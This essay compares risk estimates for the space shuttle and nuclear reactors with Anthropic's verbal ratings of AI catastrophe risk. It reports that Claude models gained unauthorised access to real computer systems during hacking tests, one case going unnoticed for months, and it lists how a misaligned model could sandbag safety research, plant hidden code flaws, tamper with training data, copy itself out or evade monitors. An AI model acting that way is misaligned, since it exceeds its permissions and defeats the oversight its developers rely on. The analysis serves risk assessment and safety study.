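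Before the Challenger accident, NASA needed a risk analysis because the shuttle was due to launch a space probe carrying plutonium. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the first study found similar boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that these figures had no quantitative justification and said the record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and put the probability of the kind of booster failure that later destroyed Challenger at 1 in 100,000.

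### What 135 flights showed

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after insulating foam from the fuel tank broke open the edge of its wing. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of 1 in 68, which is compatible with a constant risk of about 0.2% to 5% per flight, a range that includes the engineers' figure. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million.

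The risk was not constant, however. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final risk model, with everything the agency had learned from thirty years of flights, to work out how dangerous the earlier flights had been. The risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after the accidents had exposed its main causes. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, relays a newspaper account of the results: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, and 1 in 90 by 2011. (A later NASA paper gives 1 in 12 for the first flight.)

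If these estimates are right, the working engineers were also too optimistic by a factor of ten. The flight record alone can't confirm this, because the chance of exactly one loss in 25 flights is about 20% whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. The retrospective figures imply 2.6 expected losses in those flights rather than one, so they may be somewhat too high, or NASA may have been lucky.

The table compares estimates with both benchmarks. It includes two early analyses, known as Wiggins and Weatherwax, that appear in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014).

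| Estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Against 2 losses in 135 flights | Against an early risk of 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 1,500 times too low | 10,000 times too low |
| Wiggins | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 15 to 150 times too low | 100 to 1,000 times too low |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.5 times too low | 10 times too low |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 1.9 times too high | 3.5 times too low |
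| Record of earlier solid rockets | 1 in 25 | 2.7 times too high | 2.5 times too low |

The estimate in the last row uses no knowledge of the shuttle, yet it is within a factor of three of either benchmark. John Shannon, who managed the shuttle programme in 2011, said there had been no way to know the real risk at the time. There may have been no way to tell a risk of 1 in 100 from 1 in 10, but the record of other rockets was enough to reject 1 in 100,000.

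Formal analysis helped after Challenger, but it did not remove the optimism. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a contractor's study just after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78, and a more limited study in 1998 put it at 1 in 234. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding compared such studies with the retrospective figures and found the studies' estimates many times too favourable. They blame the habit of analysing hardware when most failures start with people. In one of their examples, a rocket tumbled and left its satellite in a useless orbit because someone had typed a zero instead of a one in an exponent.

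### How damage became evidence of safety

Before the Challenger accident, shuttles came back with eroded O-rings. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the ring's radius. In a test, engineers had found that a ring failed only when they cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing.

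The standard for the engines' turbine blades weakened in a similar way. Under the original rule, two samples had to run for twice the certified time without failing, and a crack counted as a failure. When cracks appeared, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the time at which inspectors had found the earliest ones. Officials then argued that only a complete fracture was a failure, which meant that no engine had failed. The blades had not changed, but anyone who estimated the risk by counting failures would have arrived at a lower number.

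Feynman suggested that managers may have given the estimate of 1 in 100,000 to reassure the government and protect their funding, or because they believed it. Jones recounts the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who first suspected misconduct but concluded that managers had sincerely followed the rules. In her account, each flight that came back with damage made the damage seem more normal. If she is right, the managers were not hiding a better estimate, so a confidential interview would not have produced one.

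Feynman found no such slippage in the shuttle's software. A separate team tested each new version as a hostile customer would, and the programmers treated any error the team found as very serious.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s, too few reactors had run for long enough to estimate the risk of an accident by counting past ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, therefore built up the risk from its parts in the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its analysts listed the sequences of failures that could melt a reactor's core, estimated the chance of each from the failure rates of equipment and operators, and added up the results. They used expert judgment where they had no data. They estimated that a reactor would have one core melt, on average, in 20,000 years of operation.

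Critics attacked the study, and the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group published its findings in Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. According to an NRC summary, the group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the margins of error were far too narrow. It also found that the study's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms. The commission then announced that it no longer regarded the study's figure for overall risk as reliable.

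The nuclear industry's side thought the study was more likely to have overstated the danger than understated it. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4. But it agrees with the review group about the margins of error, which it calls too small by a factor of 13.

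### Three core melts

Commercial reactors have since had three accidents that melted a core, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Fukushima counts as one accident because its three meltdowns shared a cause. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that reactors worldwide had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, which gives a rate of 1 accident in 5,000 reactor-years, four times the prediction. They add that the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, or ten times the prediction. This early rate is less convincing because stopping the count just after an accident inflates the rate.

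Three accidents are too few to pin down the true rate, which could be anywhere from about 1 in 1,700 to 1 in 24,000 per reactor-year. The study's figure is just inside that range. If it was right, 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.75 accidents on average, with a 4% chance of three or more. Chernobyl's reactor was of a Soviet design that the study did not cover. Without it, two accidents remain, and the chance of two or more was about 17%. The record suggests that the study was too optimistic but does not prove it. The industry's view is much harder to reconcile with the record. If core melts were 12 times rarer than the study predicted, the chance of three or more would have been about 1 in 26,000.

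The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already understood, and one such accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction. At Three Mile Island, the control room's instruments did not show operators what was wrong, which the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not cover at the time. The analysts seem to have estimated the failures they listed fairly well and missed others, much like the mechanics who overlooked faults that a diagram left out.

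### Expert panels and the rules for them

In the late 1980s the commission redid the study for five power plants in a report called NUREG-1150. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* describes the report's formal procedure for questioning experts as a response to the Lewis review and to a later review of the report's first draft. The organisers chose experts with differing views and trained them to express beliefs as probabilities and to recognise common biases. They then questioned the experts separately, wrote down their reasons and kept the spread of their answers in the results. For some questions, though, the project's own staff served as the panel.

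Nobody can say whether the panels' numbers were accurate, because at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, five reactors would average one core melt about every 4,000 years.

A comparison from the same period shows that careful procedures can still produce different answers. Two teams, one at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory and one working for the power companies, asked experts about earthquake risk at American reactor sites and reached significantly different results from essentially the same data. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996) report in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* that reviewers traced the difference mainly to how each team had combined its experts' answers.

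Kotra and colleagues wrote the commission's rules for studies of a planned nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy, which wanted to build the site, had drawn criticism for relying almost entirely on its own scientists and contractors. Under the rules, the experts should hold a broad range of independent opinions, disclose any conflicts of interest and accept that their names will appear beside their judgments. (In NUREG-1150, experts could stay anonymous.) A probability specialist and a generalist familiar with the problem train the experts, then question each one privately, asking all of them the same things and recording their reasoning. The experts see the results and may revise their answers. The final report must preserve every individual answer, and if the experts still disagree widely, it must show what difference the outlying views would make.

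The newest version, the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), adds that experts should speak for themselves, not their employers. It calls for outside reviewers from the start, when they can still change the questions, and favors workshops in which experts challenge one another. It also warns against using experts in place of data that someone could collect.

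These rules make it easier to see where a number came from, but they do little to show that it is right. The stated aim of the 2024 guidance is to represent the range of views in the technical community, but the whole community can be wrong. None of the nine steps in the 1996 rules tests experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke's method does, and the 2024 guidance leaves advice on weighting experts to future work. One of the projects it draws on involved estimating probabilities below 1 in 100,000, which are far too small to check against 15,000 reactor-years.

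### What went with better estimates

The shuttle estimates were more accurate when they came from people further from the decision to fly. Managers, who had a launch schedule and a budget to defend, gave the lowest figures. Ullian, whose job was to protect the public from stray rockets, used the failure record and came much closer. Rocketdyne's engineers were far more confident in the engine they had built than NASA's engineers were. Whether someone is an engineer may matter less than whether they will be held responsible for a high number or for an accident.

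Component data helped engineers estimate the failures they had already thought of. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a full NASA analysis would have found. For early Soviet rockets of the Soyuz family, the total risk at first was about ten times the known risk, and for the American Atlas it was about three times. The Delta rocket had almost no such gap, because its designers had replaced the parts that failed in its predecessor, Thor, which was lost in half of its first ten launches. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely explain the gap by noting that risk analyses usually describe a mature vehicle, after early flights have exposed its faults. For a new machine, it seems sensible to multiply the calculated risk by three to ten.

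Outside review had a more limited benefit. Lewis's group did not produce a better core-melt figure, but it correctly found that the study had stated its own figure with too much confidence. The Air Force's reviewers estimated the risk of booster failure much more accurately than NASA did, but NASA kept using its own number.

These conclusions are inferences from two industries and five accidents. The possible causes also overlap. NASA's managers had the most to lose from a high estimate, used data the least and could overrule their critics, so no one can tell from these cases which of these factors caused the problem.

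These cases may also exaggerate insiders' optimism, because inquiries rarely follow successes. Jones reports that a NASA analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%, and that the agency's head stopped such work for fear that the numbers would do irreparable harm. Astronauts then landed on the Moon in six of seven attempts, and NASA lost nobody in space. The analysis was far too pessimistic about the flights that took place, though Jones thinks fear of the risk was one reason the engineers made them so safe.

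## How AI developers state the chance of a serious incident

NASA's managers understated the risk of losing a shuttle by a factor of a thousand or more, but they gave a number, so Feynman could compare it with the record. AI developers more often describe the chance of a disaster in words. Since October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published several reports arguing that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. Its wording has become less reassuring as the models have grown more capable and mistakes have emerged.

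### From "very low" to "low"

In the first report, a trial run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 "very low, but not fully negligible". The risk was that the model would act on its own against its developers' intentions (misalignment) and that its actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Their published conclusions contain no probability. They called the document a risk report because they were not arguing that Anthropic had kept the risk below a level fixed in advance, so "very low" did not mean below 1% or any other limit.

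The pilot had four named authors. Two named colleagues reviewed it for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote a separate review. Both groups of reviewers endorsed the rating but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. They saw more evidence than the public did, as well as the passages Anthropic had removed from the published version.

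Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under a policy of reporting every three to six months, rated the risk of four kinds of catastrophe. It applied each rating both to the risk that Anthropic's own models add and to the risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. The two risks could be very different, but the same words would have to cover both. For example, if ten developers each added an independent risk of 0.1%, the total would be about 1%.

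The February report does give a number for severity. Anthropic was most concerned about sabotage that would cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example a proportional increase of 50% or more. But Anthropic did not give a starting point, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 2% to 3% or from 0.02% to 0.03%.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, a separate document from the same month, describes how one of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each environment used to train Claude Opus 4.6. The scores ran from 0 to 100 for how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or similarly broad ambitions. No environment scored above 18, though the scoring failed to run for a few. Nobody has counted how often environments with a score of 18 produce a power-seeking model, so the score can't be checked for calibration as a probability.

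The meaning of a risk rating in words also depends on which risks it covers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for the model Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April 2026. Three days later, the company revised two passages to clarify that they referred to risks from failures like those it had already found in that model, not to all future risks from misalignment.

Anthropic's August report, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), covers its models as of 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The table shows how the ratings have changed.

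| Risk | October 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned actions by a model | Very low, but not fully negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI that automates research | Not rated | Very low | Low |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Not rated | Very low but not negligible for known types, low for new types | Low but not negligible |

The August report includes a review by Claude itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review but had not done so when the report came out. METR reviewed two of the report's sections in the autumn.

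### Eight pathways and eight claims

Anthropic's argument about misalignment starts from eight ways a model could make a later catastrophe more likely. The model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, widely or at a few chosen points. It might leave hidden flaws in code, tamper with the data used to train later models, copy itself to outside computers or keep running inside Anthropic without permission. It might also undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in governments.

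In February, Anthropic argued that a strong case against each pathway would give fairly high assurance against the whole risk, and it rated each safeguard as a strong, moderate or weak reason for confidence. In August, it went further and divided the risk into terms that a reader could, in principle, multiply and add.

The first division separates misalignment that arises by accident from misalignment that someone creates on purpose. Anthropic then sorts accidental misalignment on the eight pathways into three kinds. Known misalignment is a kind that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing in a wide range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in particular ones. For each kind,

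risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that Anthropic fails to prevent.

Eight main claims support the argument, and most of them rate one or more of these terms.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Chance of preventing catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No rating | Somewhat likely |
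| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low | Likely |

Two of the remaining claims are that the list of pathways is sufficient and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. The first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities" (the ability to undermine Anthropic's oversight on purpose), supports most of the others. If the models had such capabilities, finding no evidence of a dangerous model would be much less reassuring.

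Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, examined the argument claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*, on his blog thezvi. He agrees that the formula is true but calls it an accounting identity, because any risk can be written as a chance multiplied by a harm. He says he doesn't know how to add up the expected harm in practice. He also notes that, as Anthropic accepts, many of its other claims would fail if the first were false.

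That dependence affects how much confidence the separate arguments can add. Anthropic gives four reasons for its claim that unknown, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Experience with earlier models and the company's assessment of the current models each suggest that it is unlikely. Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and an examination of how the current models were trained each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

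Suppose that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the four reasons are independent, and each alone would move even odds to the stated probability, multiplying the odds gives a combined chance of about 0.6%. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that a dangerous model would have shown detectable signs, together they may be little stronger than the strongest one alone, and the chance could be close to 15%. "Very unlikely" would be a fair description of 0.6% but would somewhat understate a 15% chance.

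### What "low" times "low" comes to

Anyone calculating a result from the August formula has to choose numbers for its verbal ratings. Suppose two or three terms in a product are probabilities rated "low".

| If "low" means | Two "low" terms multiplied | Three "low" terms multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

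If two readers' meanings of "low" differ by a factor of 100, their estimates will differ by a factor of 10,000 when two terms rated "low" are multiplied, and by a factor of a million when three are. The real formula is even harder to interpret because expected harm is not a probability. It could be measured in deaths, in dollars or as an increase in the chance of a later catastrophe, and a rating of "low" doesn't specify which.

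An official scale would narrow the range but might not give the answer Anthropic intends. On the scale American intelligence agencies use, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20% and "likely" means 55% to 80%. If "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm means roughly the same as "likely", 20% to 45% of the harm would get through. Multiplying that share by a 5% to 20% chance of pervasive misalignment gives 1% to 9%. A reader would still have to multiply this by the harm such misalignment would do, which none of the eight claims rates. Anthropic presumably means something much smaller, since it concludes that this part of the risk is very low, but readers have to infer the meaning of the words from that conclusion.

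Verbal ratings still support some conclusions because they can be ranked. Multiplying a low risk by the share that gets past the safeguards can't raise it, and the sum of several risks can't be lower than the largest of them. Mowshowitz uses the second rule to challenge the report. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low", but that it chose "low" out of caution. However, it had also rated the risk from engineered misalignment, which is part of the total, as low. If the words have the same meaning throughout, the overall rating could not have been "very low".

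Words are less helpful when many small risks add up to a larger one. Someone might call each of the eight pathways "low" whether its chance is 0.01% or 1%, but the total risk would be nearly a hundred times larger in the second case.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The rate was therefore about one incident per 47,000 transcripts.

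Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August among transcripts that the first scan had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in one of the institute's tests.

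These incidents are a partial test of the confidence Anthropic expressed in February. Its case that the risk was "very low" relied on noticing bad behaviour. It argued that detecting a handful of clear sabotage attempts could lead it to restrict or modify the model, so a model would have to avoid detection consistently to do great harm. The fourth break-in, which went unnoticed for about seven months, had already happened when Anthropic published this argument. Mowshowitz, who puts the number of tests with unintended internet access at 141,006, asks whether Anthropic would notice a dangerous model.

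The test is only partial because the transcripts came from evaluations, while the February argument was mainly about Claude's everyday use inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged then that its monitors did not cover every internal use and that it had not tested them end to end. The incidents make those gaps look more serious, but they don't measure how often the monitors would miss sabotage.

The incidents also do not show that a catastrophe was close. The testers had deliberately turned off safeguards that normally limit hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models that the company had described before: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company has not always explained them this way. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz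 relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that statement.

How far the rating should have moved depends on how much more likely the incidents are with dangerous models than with safe ones. Suppose someone had put the chance that the models were dangerous at 0.1%. If such break-ins are five times as likely with dangerous models, that chance should rise to about 0.5%. If they are only twice as likely, it should rise to about 0.2%. Either change might or might not justify moving from "very low" to "low", so without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell whether it reacted too much or too little.

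### Eleven months without a filter

In another failure, Anthropic went eleven months without running its biological weapons classifiers on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. These classifiers are programs that screen conversations with the models to stop people from getting dangerous help with biology. According to Mowshowitz, the gap affected roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

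The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks the missing filters are very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. But the company concluded that other unknown failures of this kind were more likely than it had thought. It acknowledged that in February it had not considered the contractors' platforms as a possible source of risk, and corrected that month's rating from "very low" to "low".

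This correction is better evidence of overconfidence than the higher ratings in August. Models became more capable between February and August, so a rating could rise even if the earlier one was right. The correction concerns the same models in the same month, and only Anthropic's knowledge had changed. Like the mechanics whose diagram left out the ignition, the company had assessed the dangers on its list and given too little weight to those missing from it.

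The danger of unfiltered access comes from the rare person who wants to build a weapon, so the 133 million exchanges should not be counted as 133 million trials of whether such access leads to an attack. If one person in a million would try, there was only about a 5% chance that the 50,000 contractors included one. A year without an attack was therefore likely whether or not the filters made any difference, and it is weak evidence about the risk if people with worse intentions had the same access.

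### What outside reviewers could check

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines the claim that the models do not pose a "significant" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe. "Significant" is no more definite than "low", so a reviewer can agree with the claim while having a different probability in mind from the people who wrote it. METR also published a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026.

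METR was more critical of the February section on automated research. In that section, Anthropic had argued that a model unable to do an entry-level researcher's job could not speed up research enough to be dangerous, and rated the risk "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. According to the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of the relevant tests for them to be informative. The rating therefore rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members.

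The survey covered the model's capabilities, including whether it could soon replace an entry-level researcher, but not the likelihood of a serious incident. Estimating that likelihood from the answers takes several more judgments, such as how quickly research would speed up and what harm would follow. Agreement among 16 colleagues would also be weaker evidence than agreement among 16 strangers, because colleagues work with the same tools and hear the same arguments.

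For the August report, Anthropic used interviews as well as tests. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate that AI had accelerated robotics research by 10% came from one person. One of the tests measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. These figures are easier to check than "low", but they too describe what a model can do, and the chance of harm would have to be estimated separately.

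Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August case on misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They say their review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mowshowitz's summary is that the reviewers doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low.

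For its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access, including to a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought those models might plausibly have passed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

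Anthropic defines that threshold as AI automation doubling the pace of AI progress from what it was before AI began to help. Because Anthropic specified a quantity, METR could examine the evidence and disagree. The two organisations also agree that the risk is "low", but their probabilities could still differ by a factor of a hundred.

Undefined risk ratings also make companies hard to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot assessment of the risk of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI operating outside their developers' control. If each developer rated this risk using its own definition of "low", the ratings would not show which company had the most to fix. An outside assessor can apply one standard to all four, but readers still need to know what its ratings mean.

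### Whether to publish numbers

Anthropic's strongest reason for using words is that its own people do not agree on a number. In August it wrote that the probabilities for automated research are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It said only that very large effects are at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything that human researchers do. In February it described the threat of new kinds of biological weapon as inherently difficult to connect to tests of what a model can do. A figure such as 0.3% could therefore suggest knowledge that nobody has. This worry should be taken seriously, because the graduates' estimates of extinction changed by a factor of 750,000 when the format changed.

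In February, Anthropic used its risk ratings to support the conclusion that continuing to develop and release AI passed a cost-benefit test for society, and it reached a similar conclusion in August. That test depends on the size of the risk. Large benefits might justify a 1 in a million chance of a global catastrophe, but a 1 in 100 chance would require a far stronger case. If Anthropic can tell that the benefits outweigh the risk, it must have at least a rough upper limit on the risk in mind, and it could publish that limit.

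Readers can check the assumptions behind a published figure. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases, expert judgment and base rates to convert test results into a yearly probability. In one scenario, AI enables more science graduates to make and use a dangerous pathogen, and the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives the assumed average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A reader who thinks that average is too high can substitute another and recalculate.

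In February, Anthropic wrote that a catastrophe from a new kind of chemical or biological weapon would take three steps, and that the whole sequence was "highly unlikely". Mowshowitz reports that in August it gave probability ranges for each step.

| Step | Anthropic's range |
|---|---|
| A given group or state attempts to develop such a weapon | 1% to 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% to 10% |
| Someone uses the weapon or releases it by accident, within a decade | 5% to 20% |

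Multiplying the steps gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group or state. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what the steps would give for about ten groups or states. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, so the estimate is imprecise, but it is still much more informative than "highly unlikely", which appears to cover anything up to 2% per decade.

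The numbers also let critics dispute particular steps. Mowshowitz thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, given the history of accidents, and that large states would be more likely to attempt such a weapon if they expected to succeed. He also objects to treating the top of the range as a cautious estimate when the whole model is so uncertain. Anthropic may have good answers, but critics could not have made the last two objections so precisely if it had written only "highly unlikely".

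A range can be useful even when its top is alarming. Anthropic notes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. It expects the weapons in this scenario to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, so at the top of its range, a 0.2% yearly chance, the expected damage would be at least twice that in its example. The range gives the chance of the catastrophe as a whole, and Anthropic still describes its models' contribution to that chance only as low.

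Any estimate, whether in words or numbers, also needs a clear definition of the event. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic explains that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning. It addresses laws that define the term with specific thresholds, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in separate documents. "Very low" may therefore not refer to the harms covered by the California law.

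On balance, the lack of consensus is a better reason to avoid publishing a single figure than to publish no figures at all. If one employee puts a risk at 0.01% and another at 5%, calling the risk "low" or giving an average would hide their disagreement. Anthropic could publish each estimate with the reasons for it, as the NRC's rules require of its expert panels.

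## Whether the methods would work on experts inside AI developers

Anthropic could publish its employees' separate estimates only if someone had first collected them carefully. No one appears to have published a study in which researchers trained an AI developer's staff to estimate the chance of a rare incident, or questioned them about one using a formal procedure such as IDEA. Companies may have paid for such work and kept it private. For now, any claim that the methods would work with these employees is an inference from how other people answered different questions.

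### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

The closest published case is the survey of 16 employees behind Anthropic's February 2026 rating for automated research. The survey was about capabilities, but it shows what can go wrong when a developer surveys its own staff. The main question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. According to METR, the lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

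Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly answered the original question. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but notes that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. Following up only on the high answers can bias a survey even without pressure. If misunderstandings had raised some answers and lowered others, Anthropic would have corrected only the ones that were too high.

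The survey's title named the safety level it was meant to help rule out, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommends neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option for chances below 1% or a space for any percentage. The space would be better, because a "below 1%" option doesn't distinguish 0.9% from 0.001%. A larger sample is possible, since Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude. Its survey on whether Claude Mythos Preview could replace researchers still had only 18 participants.

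### What outside panels have estimated

Panels from outside the developers have used more of the methods. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they do. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate how each factor in one kind of ransomware attack would change if the attackers had increasingly capable AI. The experts followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds that the experts received simple calibration exercises. All nine experts' estimates had equal weight.

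Some of the nine experts were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong. A person who disagrees with most of a group usually has reason to give a wider range, so the researchers measured how closely the width of each expert's ranges followed her distance from the group's average. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another. One participant seems to have ignored the starting value supplied for a factor and gave an estimate three times lower.

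Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about an average, not the spread between ordinary and terrible losses, so the companion paper recommends modelling tail risks separately. For simplicity, that paper also assigns no probability to pathways that nobody listed.

Larger panels have estimated catastrophes directly. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer in several rounds and see one another's anonymous reasons. Assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a different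 panel's answers from May and June 2026. In the institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity specialists and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic.

| Panel | Event | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, within five years | 21.5% (mean) |
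| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid (medians) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, per year | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reaches certain capabilities (medians) |

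The 21.5% and the 62% are hard to reconcile. The 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage happens by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that, if it does, it comes by 2031. Together, these imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability, 21.5%, to a single kind of risk, even though their threshold for deaths was a million.

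Part of the explanation is that Saeri and colleagues also counted losses over $100 billion and civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. The format may matter too, because their experts spread probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and someone who had no idea and split it evenly would give catastrophe 20%. A few alarmed people can also greatly raise the mean. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

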